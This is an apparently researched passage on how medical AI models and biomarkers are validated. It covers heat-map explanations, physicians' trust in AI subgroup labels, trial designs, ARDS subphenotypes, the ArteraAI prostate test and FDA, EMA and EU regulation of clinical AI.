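Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy with AI, in percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals.

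| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when heat maps were shown, but the difference was not statistically significant (−2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is still possible, but even 7 points would not have made up for the accuracy lost to the biased models.

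*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heat maps. But they read the same 912 images first without the heat maps and then with them, so some of the improvement could come from having seen the images before. The study also did not test whether heat maps protect doctors from a biased model.

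Written explanations can also mislead people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made members of the public more likely to trust the tool whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

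### Will doctors notice that a subgroup is false?

Even if an explanation does not expose a false subgroup, doctors might still notice from their patients' results that it is false. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a drug and half less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

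The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
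| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions helped hide the error. They treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. Because the "highly sensitive" group got the drug more often, about 65% of them would have recovered, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" group. This difference made the labels look correct. The second experiment is more worrying because both groups recovered at the same rate whatever the physicians did.

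The task was much simpler than real practice. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients and were not told whether the AI had been validated. The experiments also had no comparison group with labels from another source, so they do not show that physicians trust AI labels more than other labels. But the results are a good reason not to rely on physicians' impressions to detect a false subgroup, and the same researchers had earlier found similar errors among members of the public. Someone needs to count the outcomes of treated and untreated patients in each group.

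### What an explanation can count for in a validation file

A validation file is the collected evidence that a model or pattern is fit for its intended use. An explanation belongs in the file mainly as a record of how researchers looked for errors.

| Claim | What an explanation can add | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not rely on an artefact | Suspicious inputs to investigate | Tests that change or remove those inputs |
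| The model works in other hospitals | Inputs that might differ there | External validation |
| A protein helps to cause the disease | A candidate for further study | Laboratory experiments or a causal analysis |
| A treatment works better in one group | A description of the group | An interaction test in new trial data |
| Doctors will notice the model's errors | Something for doctors to examine | An experiment that includes wrong predictions |

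Researchers should ask people who know how the data were collected to review the model's most important inputs, then test anything suspicious. Finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden fault.

The file should also show how much the explanation varies. Researchers can rerun the explanation software, retrain the model with different settings and patients, and report how often each input ranks near the top. They should group closely correlated inputs instead of naming one as the cause. A single patient's explanation is not enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which people of nearly the same age had age scores with opposite signs. If the ranking changes easily across these runs, researchers should not present it as a biological finding, even if the model is accurate.

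## What shows that treating patients by the pattern helps them?

A biomarker has *clinical validity* if its results reliably match or predict the intended health outcome. It has *clinical utility* if patients do better when doctors use those results to guide care than when they don't. Treating patients according to a clinically valid biomarker can still harm them.

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. In the 1980s, many doctors gave them drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with placebo in 1,498 such patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Although the extra beats were a valid warning sign, treating them with these drugs increased deaths. Over about ten months, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo.

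### Three ways to test a marker in a trial

Suppose 40% of patients with a disease have a certain blood marker, and 30% of patients die, with or without the marker. A new drug cuts the death rate to 20% among patients with the marker. Among the rest, it might do nothing or work just as well. Researchers could run three kinds of trial.

1. *Enrichment design:* they enrol only patients with the marker and randomly assign them to the drug or usual care.
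2. *Marker-stratified design:* they enrol everyone, measure the marker, and randomly assign treatment within each group.
3. *Marker-strategy design:* they randomly assign patients to marker-guided care, in which only those with the marker get the drug, or to usual care, in which nobody does.

The table shows the reduction in deaths per 100 patients expected in each trial with the drug or strategy. The last column gives the number of patients needed for 80% power if the drug helps only patients with the marker. For the stratified design, the 80% power is for the interaction test.

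| Design | If the drug helps only patients with the marker | If the drug helps everyone equally | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 10 | 10 | About 580, after testing 1,450 |
| Marker-stratified | 10 with the marker, 0 without | 10 with the marker, 10 without | About 2,550 |
| Marker-strategy | 4 | 4 | About 3,950 |

Only the stratified design can distinguish the two possibilities. It shows whether the marker predicts who benefits from treatment, but not whether using the test would help patients in ordinary hospitals, where results may arrive late or doctors may ignore them.

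The enrichment design, which enrolls only patients with the marker, needs the fewest patients. It shows whether the drug works in those patients, but not whether the marker predicts who benefits. For example, a new trial of lanabecestat in slow progressors only could not show whether rapid progressors would benefit too. The design suits drugs such as the melanoma treatment vemurafenib, which early evidence suggested would not work in patients without the marker.

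The strategy design tests the whole process of measuring the marker and acting on it. Of every 100 patients in the marker-guided group, 40 get the drug and 8 of them die, while 60 do not get it and 18 of them die. That makes 26 deaths, compared with 30 under usual care. The trial needs many patients because 60% of them would get the same treatment in either group. It can also make marker-guided care look like a success when treating everyone would be better. If the drug helps everyone, giving it to all 100 patients would cut deaths to 20. Adding a third group in which everyone gets the drug would show this.

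### Two types of acute respiratory distress syndrome

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is sudden lung failure, usually after an infection or injury, in which inflammation fills the lungs with fluid. Between 30% and 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes* (Shao, Bai and colleagues, 2026). No drug has consistently helped patients with ARDS as a whole. Merola, Battaglini and Rocco (2026) argue in *One syndrome, many diseases* that trials may have failed partly because they combined patients with different biology.

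In 2014, researchers led by Carolyn Calfee looked for types of ARDS in two earlier US trials of ventilator settings, with 473 and 549 patients. They used *latent class analysis*, which assumes that patients come from a few hidden groups and estimates each patient's probability of belonging to each group. They included measurements from the start of the trials but not what happened to the patients later.

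Patients in both trials fell into the same two types. Those with the hyperinflammatory type, about 30% of the total, had more inflammatory proteins in their blood, lower blood pressure and more acidic blood. Within 90 days, 44% of them died in one trial and 51% in the other, compared with 23% and 19% of patients with the hypoinflammatory type.

The second trial had compared higher and lower air pressure in the lungs between breaths. With higher pressure, deaths were lower in the hyperinflammatory type (42% against 51%) but higher in the other type (24% against 16%). The interaction test gave a p-value of 0.049, which is weak evidence that the types could guide treatment.

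The number of types was partly a judgement, as with the depression biotypes. One statistical test favoured two types over three, but another measure of fit kept improving as the researchers added more types. In *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials*, Villar, Szakmany and colleagues (2025) question why there should be only two, when doctors often divide illnesses into three grades. However, researchers have since found similar pairs of types in several other trials, a much better record than the depression biotypes have.

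### Conflicting results for two statins

Statins lower cholesterol and also reduce inflammation in laboratory studies, so researchers hoped they would help people with ARDS. The HARP-2 trial compared simvastatin with placebo in 540 patients in the UK and Ireland and found no overall benefit. Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues then used stored blood and clinical records to sort 539 of the patients by type (*Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin*, 2018).

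| Type | Died within 28 days, simvastatin | Died within 28 days, placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperinflammatory | 27 of 84 (32%) | 46 of 102 (45%) |
| Hypoinflammatory | 29 of 178 (16%) | 30 of 175 (17%) |

Among hyperinflammatory patients, survival over the 28 days was significantly better with simvastatin in a test that accounts for when patients died (p = 0.008). Comparing only the number of deaths gives a p-value of about 0.07. The interaction test was not significant (p = 0.14).

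The finding still deserved a follow-up because Calfee and colleagues had predicted that hyperinflammatory patients would benefit more, examined only one way of dividing the patients, and had a plausible mechanism. They also wrote that doctors should not treat patients on this basis without a new trial.

A similar reanalysis did not support the idea. *Latent class analysis of ARDS subphenotypes* (2018) examined SAILS, a trial of rosuvastatin in 745 people whose ARDS came from an infection. It found the same two types, with 40% of patients in the hyperinflammatory group, but rosuvastatin made no difference to their outcomes. The two statins may act differently in ARDS, or the SAILS patients may have been less likely to respond. Or the benefit in HARP-2 may have been due to chance. Only a new trial of simvastatin could show which is right.

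### Identifying the types at the bedside

A new trial would have to identify each patient's type within hours, but latent class analysis needs data from a large group of patients. Researchers therefore built a logistic regression model that uses only three blood measurements: the inflammatory proteins interleukin-6 and soluble TNF receptor-1, and bicarbonate, which falls as blood becomes more acidic. The model reproduces the original types with an AUC of 0.94.

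Reddy, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)*, tested this model in 30 intensive care units in the UK and Ireland. Staff measured the two proteins with a benchtop device that took about an hour. The device failed in 22 patients (4%). Of the 490 patients it could classify, 18% had the hyperinflammatory type.

Within 60 days, 45 of 88 hyperinflammatory patients (51%) had died, compared with 111 of 398 hypoinflammatory patients (28%). The hyperinflammatory patients were more severely ill to begin with, but their odds of death were still 2.3 times as high (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0) after adjustment for age, sex, hospital, a general severity score and oxygen levels.

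Reddy and colleagues also found a problem with analytical validity when they measured the same proteins with an established laboratory method and a second automated device, called ELLA. Both automated devices missed patients whom the laboratory method identified as hyperinflammatory, and ELLA missed more, so a patient's type could depend on which device the hospital used. In the hyperinflammatory group, the typical level of soluble TNF receptor-1 was 14,291 picograms per millilitre with the laboratory method and 6,356 with ELLA.

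PHIND is good evidence of clinical validity but not of clinical utility, because nobody chose treatments according to the types. Reddy and colleagues call the types "clinically meaningful and actionable", but only "clinically meaningful" has solid support. Randox, which makes the benchtop device, helped fund the study, although the researchers state that funders had no role in its design or analysis.

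### The trials now treating patients by type

PANTHER is a randomised trial that tests whether the types should guide treatment. According to its entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025), staff determine each patient's type and then randomly assign the patient to simvastatin, usual care or baricitinib, another drug that reduces inflammation. The first patient enrolled in November 2025. The target is 1,563 patients, and the trial is due to end in May 2029.

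Researchers plan to enrol 300 patients in a related US trial. UCSF's *Precision Medicine Adaptive Network Platform Trial in Hypoxemic Acute Respiratory Failure* describes a marker-stratified design, in which researchers randomly assign patients to treatments within each type and regularly analyse the results, so they can stop a treatment early if it clearly works or clearly does not. This design can show whether a drug helps one type more than the other. The trial will use the ELLA device, so it may put some hyperinflammatory patients in the wrong group unless the researchers adjust the model for it.

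The main outcome in the UK trial combines deaths with the number of days in the first 28 that patients spend without support for their breathing or circulation. A drug could improve this measure without saving any lives if it got survivors off ventilators sooner, which would still be a real benefit. The researchers will report deaths separately.

The trial may also have limited power in the hyperinflammatory group. If 18% of the 1,563 patients are hyperinflammatory, as in PHIND, the group will have about 280 patients, or 94 per treatment. That would give the trial about 44% power to detect a fall in mortality from 45% to 32%, the difference seen in HARP-2. The trial should have more power to detect a difference in the combined outcome, because that outcome uses more information about each patient.

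Villar and colleagues doubt that simvastatin should be in the trial before researchers have better defined who might benefit. They argue that the types may simply reflect the body's response to infection, since most patients in the original studies had sepsis or pneumonia. This is plausible, because 57% of hyperinflammatory patients in PHIND had sepsis, compared with 34% of the others. But a type that reflects infection could still predict who benefits from a drug, and a randomised trial is the right way to test that. One of the critics, Tamas Szakmany, is also an author of the PHIND study.

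Patients can also change type as their illness develops, so a drug that suits a patient on the first day may not suit them a week later. A trial that classifies patients only once cannot fully account for this. As of October 2026, Shao and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not yet support choosing drugs by type in routine care.

### Two trials in sepsis

Two completed trials selected sepsis patients by blood tests, and they only partly support the claim that matching treatment to biology works in intensive care. In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Van Nynatten, Fraser and colleagues (2026) present both trials as signs that it does.

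ImmunoSep used two tests to identify sepsis patients whose immune systems were either overactive or exhausted, then randomly assigned them to placebo or a drug chosen for their immune state. The drug for overactive immune systems was anakinra, which blocks an inflammatory signal, and the drug for exhausted ones was interferon gamma, which stimulates immune cells.

The primary outcome was an improvement of at least 1.4 points by day 9 on a 24-point scale of organ failure. Of the patients on a matched drug, 46 of 131 (35%) improved by that much, compared with 26 of 145 (18%) on placebo (p = 0.002). Deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on them. The organ failure score is only an intermediate measure.

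ImmunoSep also could not show that matching the drug to the patient's immune state mattered, because nobody with an overactive immune system got interferon gamma and nobody with an exhausted one got anakinra. Giving patients the opposite drug might be unethical, but without a comparison of that kind, the trial shows only that the drugs beat placebo in the patients selected for them.

The Tigris trial tested a filter that removes endotoxin, a bacterial toxin, from the blood. It enrolled about 150 patients with septic shock and high endotoxin activity, and assigned twice as many to the filter as to standard care. The primary outcome was death within 28 days, and Van Nynatten and colleagues report a 95.3% probability that the filter reduced these deaths. This Bayesian result combines the trial's data with earlier evidence. It does not measure the size of any benefit.

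The earlier evidence came from EUPHRATES, a trial of the same filter in 450 patients. That trial also selected patients with high endotoxin activity, but 37.7% of those treated with the filter died within 28 days, compared with 34.5% of those given a sham treatment. Researchers then found a more favourable result after excluding patients with the highest endotoxin activity, and Tigris enrolled patients within the remaining range. Using results from a subgroup chosen this way as earlier evidence could make the new trial's results look too favourable.

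Tigris was also open-label, so doctors knew who had received the filter. Death is hard to misjudge, but this knowledge could have influenced other care, including decisions to withdraw life support. A larger trial analyzed using only its own data would give a clearer answer.

### When stored samples can replace a new trial

Researchers can sometimes test a new marker without recruiting new patients. If a finished trial randomly assigned a treatment and kept blood or tissue taken before treatment began, they can measure the marker in those samples. The comparison is still randomised, because the treatment could not have affected the samples. In 2009, Richard Simon, Soonmyung Paik and Daniel Hayes proposed conditions under which such a study can provide evidence nearly as strong as that from a new trial.

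1. The trial randomly assigned the treatment that the marker is meant to guide.
2. Enough patients have usable samples to give adequate power, and these patients resemble the rest of the trial. If only large tumours left spare tissue, for example, the result may not apply to small ones.
3. The test gives accurate results on old samples.
4. Researchers fix the test and write the analysis plan before measuring anything.
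5. A second, similar trial gives the same result.

The bowel cancer drugs cetuximab and panitumumab block a receptor that signals cancer cells to grow, but a mutation in the KRAS gene can keep that signal on. In 2008, researchers tested stored tumour samples from 92% of the patients in a panitumumab trial. The hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse or the patient dying was 0.45 without the mutation and 0.99 with it. A similar study of cetuximab found hazard ratios for death of 0.55 and 0.98. In 2009, the FDA changed both drugs' labels to advise against using them in patients with these mutations. A new trial to confirm this would have had to give many patients a drug that was unlikely to help them.

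The statin studies in ARDS also used stored samples from randomised trials, but they did not meet the last condition. Even a study that meets all five conditions cannot show whether hospitals can use the test properly, and its results may be out of date if other parts of treatment have changed.

### The ArteraAI prostate test

Doctors began using an AI test for prostate cancer on evidence from archived trials. Men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer often also take hormone therapy, which lowers or blocks testosterone. This therapy makes the cancer less likely to spread, but it can cause hot flushes, tiredness, weaker bones and loss of sexual function. Doctors would like to avoid giving it to men who gain nothing from it.

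The ArteraAI Prostate Test, made by the US company Artera, combines digital images of biopsy slides with details such as a man's age, cancer stage and level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein. In 2022, Andre Esteva and colleagues described a version trained and tested on data from 5,654 men in five randomised trials. It predicted the spread of cancer better than standard risk groups did, but this showed only that it was prognostic.

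Daniel Spratt and colleagues tested whether a version of the model could predict who would benefit from hormone therapy. They trained it on four trials and then, without changing it further, applied it to a fifth, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. In 2023 they published the results for 1,594 men, who had typically been followed for about 15 years.

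| Test result | Men | Hazard ratio for distant spread with hormone therapy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Negative | 1,051 | 0.92 | 0.59 to 1.43 |

The interaction test gave a p-value of 0.01. This is far stronger evidence than most subgroup claims have, because the model was fixed and was tested in a separate randomised trial. About 80% of the trial's eligible men had usable data.

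The study has four important limitations. Its main outcome was the spread of cancer, not death. The 2023 paper tested the model's prediction of benefit from short-term hormone therapy in only one trial, so it did not meet the condition of a second, similar trial. Men in RTOG 9408 received lower doses of radiation than doctors now use, and hormone therapy may help less when radiation is more effective. Several of the researchers worked for Artera.

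The result for men who tested negative is the hardest to act on. Its confidence interval includes a 41% reduction in the rate of spread with hormone therapy, so the study does not prove that these men can safely skip the treatment. Their risk of spread may be low enough that many would accept this uncertainty to avoid the side effects, but doctors should explain the uncertainty to them.

Evidence for one treatment also does not carry over to another. In 2025, British researchers reported on an Artera algorithm in men with high-risk prostate cancer who had joined a trial of abiraterone, a stronger hormone drug. Over five years, the drug cut deaths from prostate cancer from 17% to 9% among men who tested positive. Among the rest, it cut them from 7% to 4%, which was not statistically significant. These are relative reductions of 47% and 43%, so on these figures the algorithm mainly identified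 men at higher risk. That can still help doctors decide who should take abiraterone, which has serious side effects, since the drug prevented eight deaths per 100 men in one group and three in the other.

In 2025, the FDA authorised the software ArteraAI Prostate to forecast long-term outcomes, but not to predict who benefits from hormone therapy. Artera has offered those predictions through a test run in its own laboratory, and US treatment guidelines include the test among the tools doctors can consider.

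When the FDA authorised the software, no randomised trial had reported whether men do better when doctors use the test. The most useful trial would randomly assign men who test negative to modern radiotherapy with or without hormone therapy. If 6% of them would develop distant spread within 15 years, and doctors would accept an increase of up to three percentage points from skipping hormone therapy, the trial would need to follow about 1,550 men for 15 years. Researchers could get an answer much sooner by running the test on biopsy slides from a finished trial that used modern radiation doses, if enough slides survive.

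## What do regulators and reporting standards ask for?

Regulators review a product for the use its maker claims, which is why the FDA could authorise Artera's prostate software only for forecasting. The FDA calls the exact role a model or biomarker plays in a decision its *context of use*.

The rules differ in legal force. Companies must obey laws, including EU regulations. Guidance from the FDA or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, describes what reviewers expect. A company can take another approach if it can justify it. Researchers write reporting standards, which are voluntary unless a journal or funder requires them.

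### The FDA's seven steps for AI in drug applications

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, published in January 2025, gives the most detailed advice on AI models in drug development. It applies when a company uses a model to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The uses it lists include finding disease subtypes and predictors of progression.

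Suppose a company planned a new trial of lanabecestat, the failed Alzheimer's drug, and used the model from the AMARANTH reanalysis to admit only slow progressors. The seven steps would work like this:

1. *Define the question.* Which people with early Alzheimer's disease will progress slowly?
2. *Define the context of use.* The model scores each applicant before treatment, and only people it classes as slow progressors can join. The company also states whether doctors will use any other information.
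3. *Assess the model risk.* This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision.
4. *Plan the tests.* The company describes the model, its training data and how people labelled those data. It also plans a test on independent data, such as patients from a different trial or health system, and reports every performance figure with a confidence interval.
5. *Carry out the plan,* preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
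6. *Report the results,* including any departures from the plan.
7. *Decide whether the model is adequate.* If it is not, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model or give up that use.

The fourth step would expose weaknesses in this model. The company would need to test it on people other than the volunteers whose data trained it, and to justify the doubtful labels given to some of those volunteers.

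The FDA illustrates the third step with two invented examples. The last row of the table applies the same reasoning to lanabecestat.

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence of an error | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone decides which trial participants can go home instead of being monitored for a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
| Checks how full drug vials are, while staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
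| Alone decides who can join a lanabecestat trial | High | Medium or high, because a similar drug worsened patients' decline | Probably high |

A company can lower the risk by giving the model less influence, for example by having specialists review each decision. The FDA then expects the company to test the specialists and the model together.

Completing all seven steps would show that the model identifies slow progressors, but not that lanabecestat works better in them.

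In machine learning, "validation data" often means the data used to choose between versions of a model. The FDA calls these tuning data and does not count them as an independent test.

### Is the guidance final?

The guidance was still a draft in the latest FDA records from 2026. The agency's page on *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* described it as a draft in June, and the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the drug guidances issued from 12 January to 20 October. Even a final version would not be legally binding. The draft also excludes drug discovery, so it does not cover a company's search for promising subgroups or biomarkers until the company uses the results to support an application.

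Two related guidances became final in 2026. One, from April, covers how laboratories validate biomarker measurements. The other, an international guideline called M14 that the FDA issued in March, covers drug safety studies that use real-world data such as health records. M14 is relevant to confounding but does not cover claims that a drug works better in one group.

In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA published ten joint principles of good AI practice for generating evidence about drugs (FDA, 2026). They include a clear context of use, careful documentation of data, tests that match the level of risk, and monitoring throughout a model's life. The principles are brief and non-binding. They give companies working in both markets a common starting point, but set no standard for how much evidence is enough.

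### What the EMA says about subgroups and AI

The EMA's guideline on subgroups in confirmatory trials, in force since August 2019, covers claims like the one about lanabecestat. Under the guideline, companies should consider before the trial which features are likely to change a drug's effect. When a subgroup looks different, reviewers consider whether the difference is biologically plausible, whether other trials found it and whether the company predicted it.

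The guideline is strictest about trials that failed overall. If the main test fails, a good subgroup result cannot formally confirm that the drug works, and the company will normally need a new trial. The AMARANTH finding would therefore justify a new trial but not approval.

The EMA also published a reflection paper on AI in September 2024, which sets out the agency's current thinking and carries less weight than a guideline. For late-stage trials, the EMA wants companies to freeze the model and every step of data processing before anyone opens the data that will test the hypothesis. This is the same precaution as locking a molecular test. The EMA prefers interpretable models but will consider an opaque one if the company shows that interpretable ones do not perform well enough.

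Unlike the FDA's draft, the EMA's paper covers drug discovery. The EMA regards most discovery work as low risk because the company bears the consequences of a mistake, but it expects higher standards if the results become part of the evidence for approval.

### How a biomarker tool becomes "qualified"

Through a process called *qualification*, a company can ask the FDA or the EMA to assess a measurement tool once for use in many drug trials. In the United States, the developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence. If the FDA qualifies the tool, any drug company can use it in the approved context of use without justifying it again. The EMA gives confidential advice while work is under way and publishes an opinion when it judges the evidence sufficient.

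AIM-NASH, made by the US company PathAI, was the first AI tool to pass both processes. It scores liver biopsies in trials for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The EMA qualified it in March 2025 and the FDA in December 2025.

Trials need such a tool because pathologists often disagree about biopsies. Beth Davison and colleagues reported in 2020 that, for 46% of the patients enrolled in one trial, at least one of three pathologists judged that the biopsy did not meet the entry criteria. Such errors let ineligible patients into trials and make a drug's effect harder to detect.

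PathAI trained the model on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine trials. The company then tested whether the scores stayed the same when slides were rescanned, and whether pathologists did better with the tool than without it. In results published in 2024, pathologists agreed more closely with an expert panel about inflammation and swollen liver cells when they used the tool. They did about equally well with and without it on fat and scarring.

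AIM-NASH's context of use is limited to helping a pathologist score biopsies in MASH trials. The pathologist examines the slide, accepts or rejects the tool's scores and remains responsible for the result. The EMA accepted readings by one pathologist using the tool, instead of requiring the usual agreement among three. It qualified a locked version, so PathAI would need a new assessment after any major change.

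This is strong evidence of analytical validity. Testing pathologists and the tool together was also right, since doctors can follow a biased model even when they can see what it highlights. But qualification does not show that a drug that improves biopsy scores helps patients live longer, and it does not approve the tool for diagnosis in ordinary care. By mid-2025, the FDA's biomarker programme had qualified fewer than ten biomarkers.

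### How the FDA reviews AI devices

Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment can legally count as a medical device. There are three main ways to get it onto the US market.

- *510(k) clearance:* the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
- *De Novo classification:* the company shows that a new kind of device with low or moderate risk is reasonably safe and effective. Artera's prostate software took this route.
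- *Premarket approval:* the company provides stronger evidence for a high-risk device, usually including clinical studies.

By July 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, up from 950 in August 2024, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. Most came through the 510(k) route, which often requires no clinical trial (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2026). A device can qualify by being equivalent to an older one that was never shown to help patients. In a 2025 report, experts from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* also wrote that clearance "does not necessarily require demonstration of improved clinical outcomes" (quoted in Medical Economics).

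Companies do not always need a new review when they update a model. A *predetermined change control plan* lists the changes a company expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on using them for AI devices in December 2024, as BioWorld reported. For a sepsis model, a plan might let the company recalibrate predictions every year if the new version passes a test on recent patients who were not in its training data. The company would still need to make a new submission before using the model in children. The plans suit expected kinds of dataset shift, such as a gradual change in disease rates, better than unexpected ones.

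The FDA has not decided how to regulate generative AI devices, such as a chatbot that answers open-ended questions about a patient. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a non-binding discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes the idea as a competency-based approach in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

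Many tools fall outside device review. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions if the doctors can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The FDA has recently relaxed its oversight of such tools, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. It assumes that doctors will notice when software is wrong, which the experiments with heat maps and false patient labels call into question.

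The other exception is for tests that a laboratory develops and runs itself, such as Artera's prediction of who benefits from hormone therapy. The FDA tried to bring these tests under device rules in 2024, but a federal court struck down the change in March 2025 and the agency withdrew it that September. Laboratories must still meet federal quality standards, which cover how accurately they measure but not whether patients benefit from the test.

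### EU and UK rules

The EU regulates diagnostic tests under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since May 2022. A company must show that the marker is linked to the disease, that the test measures it accurately, and that results match patients' actual condition. These requirements correspond to analytical and clinical validity, and do not generally include a trial showing that the test improves patients' outcomes. Tests already on sale under the old rules have until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 to comply, depending on their risk. A similar regulation covers most other medical software.

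The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI. This includes AI that is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Companies will have to manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep logs and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to delay them until 2 August 2028. The Act exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research, so it does not cover a university's search of a biobank.

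In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed simplifying the device rules and reducing their overlap with the AI Act. The proposal has no legal effect until the Parliament and the member states adopt it.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under device rules from 2002, amended since. The rules put much software in the lowest risk class, where the maker certifies its own product. The MHRA plans to move some of it into higher classes. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test difficult products together. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to recommend new rules.

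The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on what to buy, publishes separate evidence standards for digital products. It considers whether a product improves care enough to justify its cost, which device regulators generally do not.

### What falls outside the rules

Companies can avoid review by carefully wording how they describe their products. The Bipartisan Policy Center says some deliberately avoid medical claims or present their products as general wellness tools. Software for scheduling appointments or approving insurance claims can also affect care without being a medical device. Such software can cause serious harm, as the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did.

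Regulation has a larger gap for models that a hospital builds and uses on its own patients. In the United States, such a model might meet the legal definition of a medical device, but the FDA has concentrated on products that companies sell. EU law lets hospitals make devices for their own use without outside approval if they meet conditions on quality, safety and documentation and do not supply them to other institutions.

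No regulator reviews a finding that a doctor reads in a journal and acts on directly. Suppose a cardiologist reads the Mayo Clinic study of dapagliflozin and stops prescribing the drug to patients in the "harmful" group. Nobody has sold a product or asked for approval, and regulators do not usually supervise individual prescribing decisions. The main protection comes from journals, the panels that write treatment guidelines, and other doctors.

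Voluntary advice partly fills the gap for hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, recommend that each hospital test models on its own patients before use and keep monitoring them. But legal scholars warn in an article described by OR Manager (2025) that smaller hospitals may lack the means to do this.

### Gottlieb's proposal for academic hospitals

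In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, proposed that Congress create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb wants these models regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

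Gottlieb had already criticised the FDA in 2025 for discouraging useful software, arguing in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that makers of electronic health records left analytical tools out of their products to avoid a costly review. The FDA had reasons to be cautious. According to Healthcare Dive, it finalised the policy after researchers found that Epic's widely used sepsis model performed poorly.

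Regulators have good scientific reasons to treat local models differently. A hospital that builds a model can test it on the kind of patients it will be used for, which reduces the risk of dataset shift. The hospital may also know how its staff record data. A full commercial review would make little sense for a model used in one ward.

The main objection is that academic hospitals may not be able to check their own work. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), Robert Califf, another former FDA commissioner, warns in the *JAMA* summit report that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues (2024) at the Mayo Clinic write in *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* that academic centres lack agreed best practices for managing AI's risks.

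The Duke chemotherapy trials are a more worrying precedent because they resumed after a review by people outside the hospital who had not seen the latest criticism. Separate rules would need to give such reviewers access to the data, code and known objections.

Others want more central control. An expert quoted by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a federal office, funded by developers' fees, to certify AI that makes clinical decisions on its own. The office would apply one standard everywhere, but its certificate could not show that a model works in each hospital. The Epic results varied so much between hospitals that hospitals would still need to test models themselves.

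### Does turnover at the FDA matter?

The FDA has lost several of the people responsible for its AI policy. The journalist Kelly Bilodeau reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that commissioner Marty Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left by July 2026. Tala Fakhouri, listed as a contact in the 2025 draft guidance, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work on AI.

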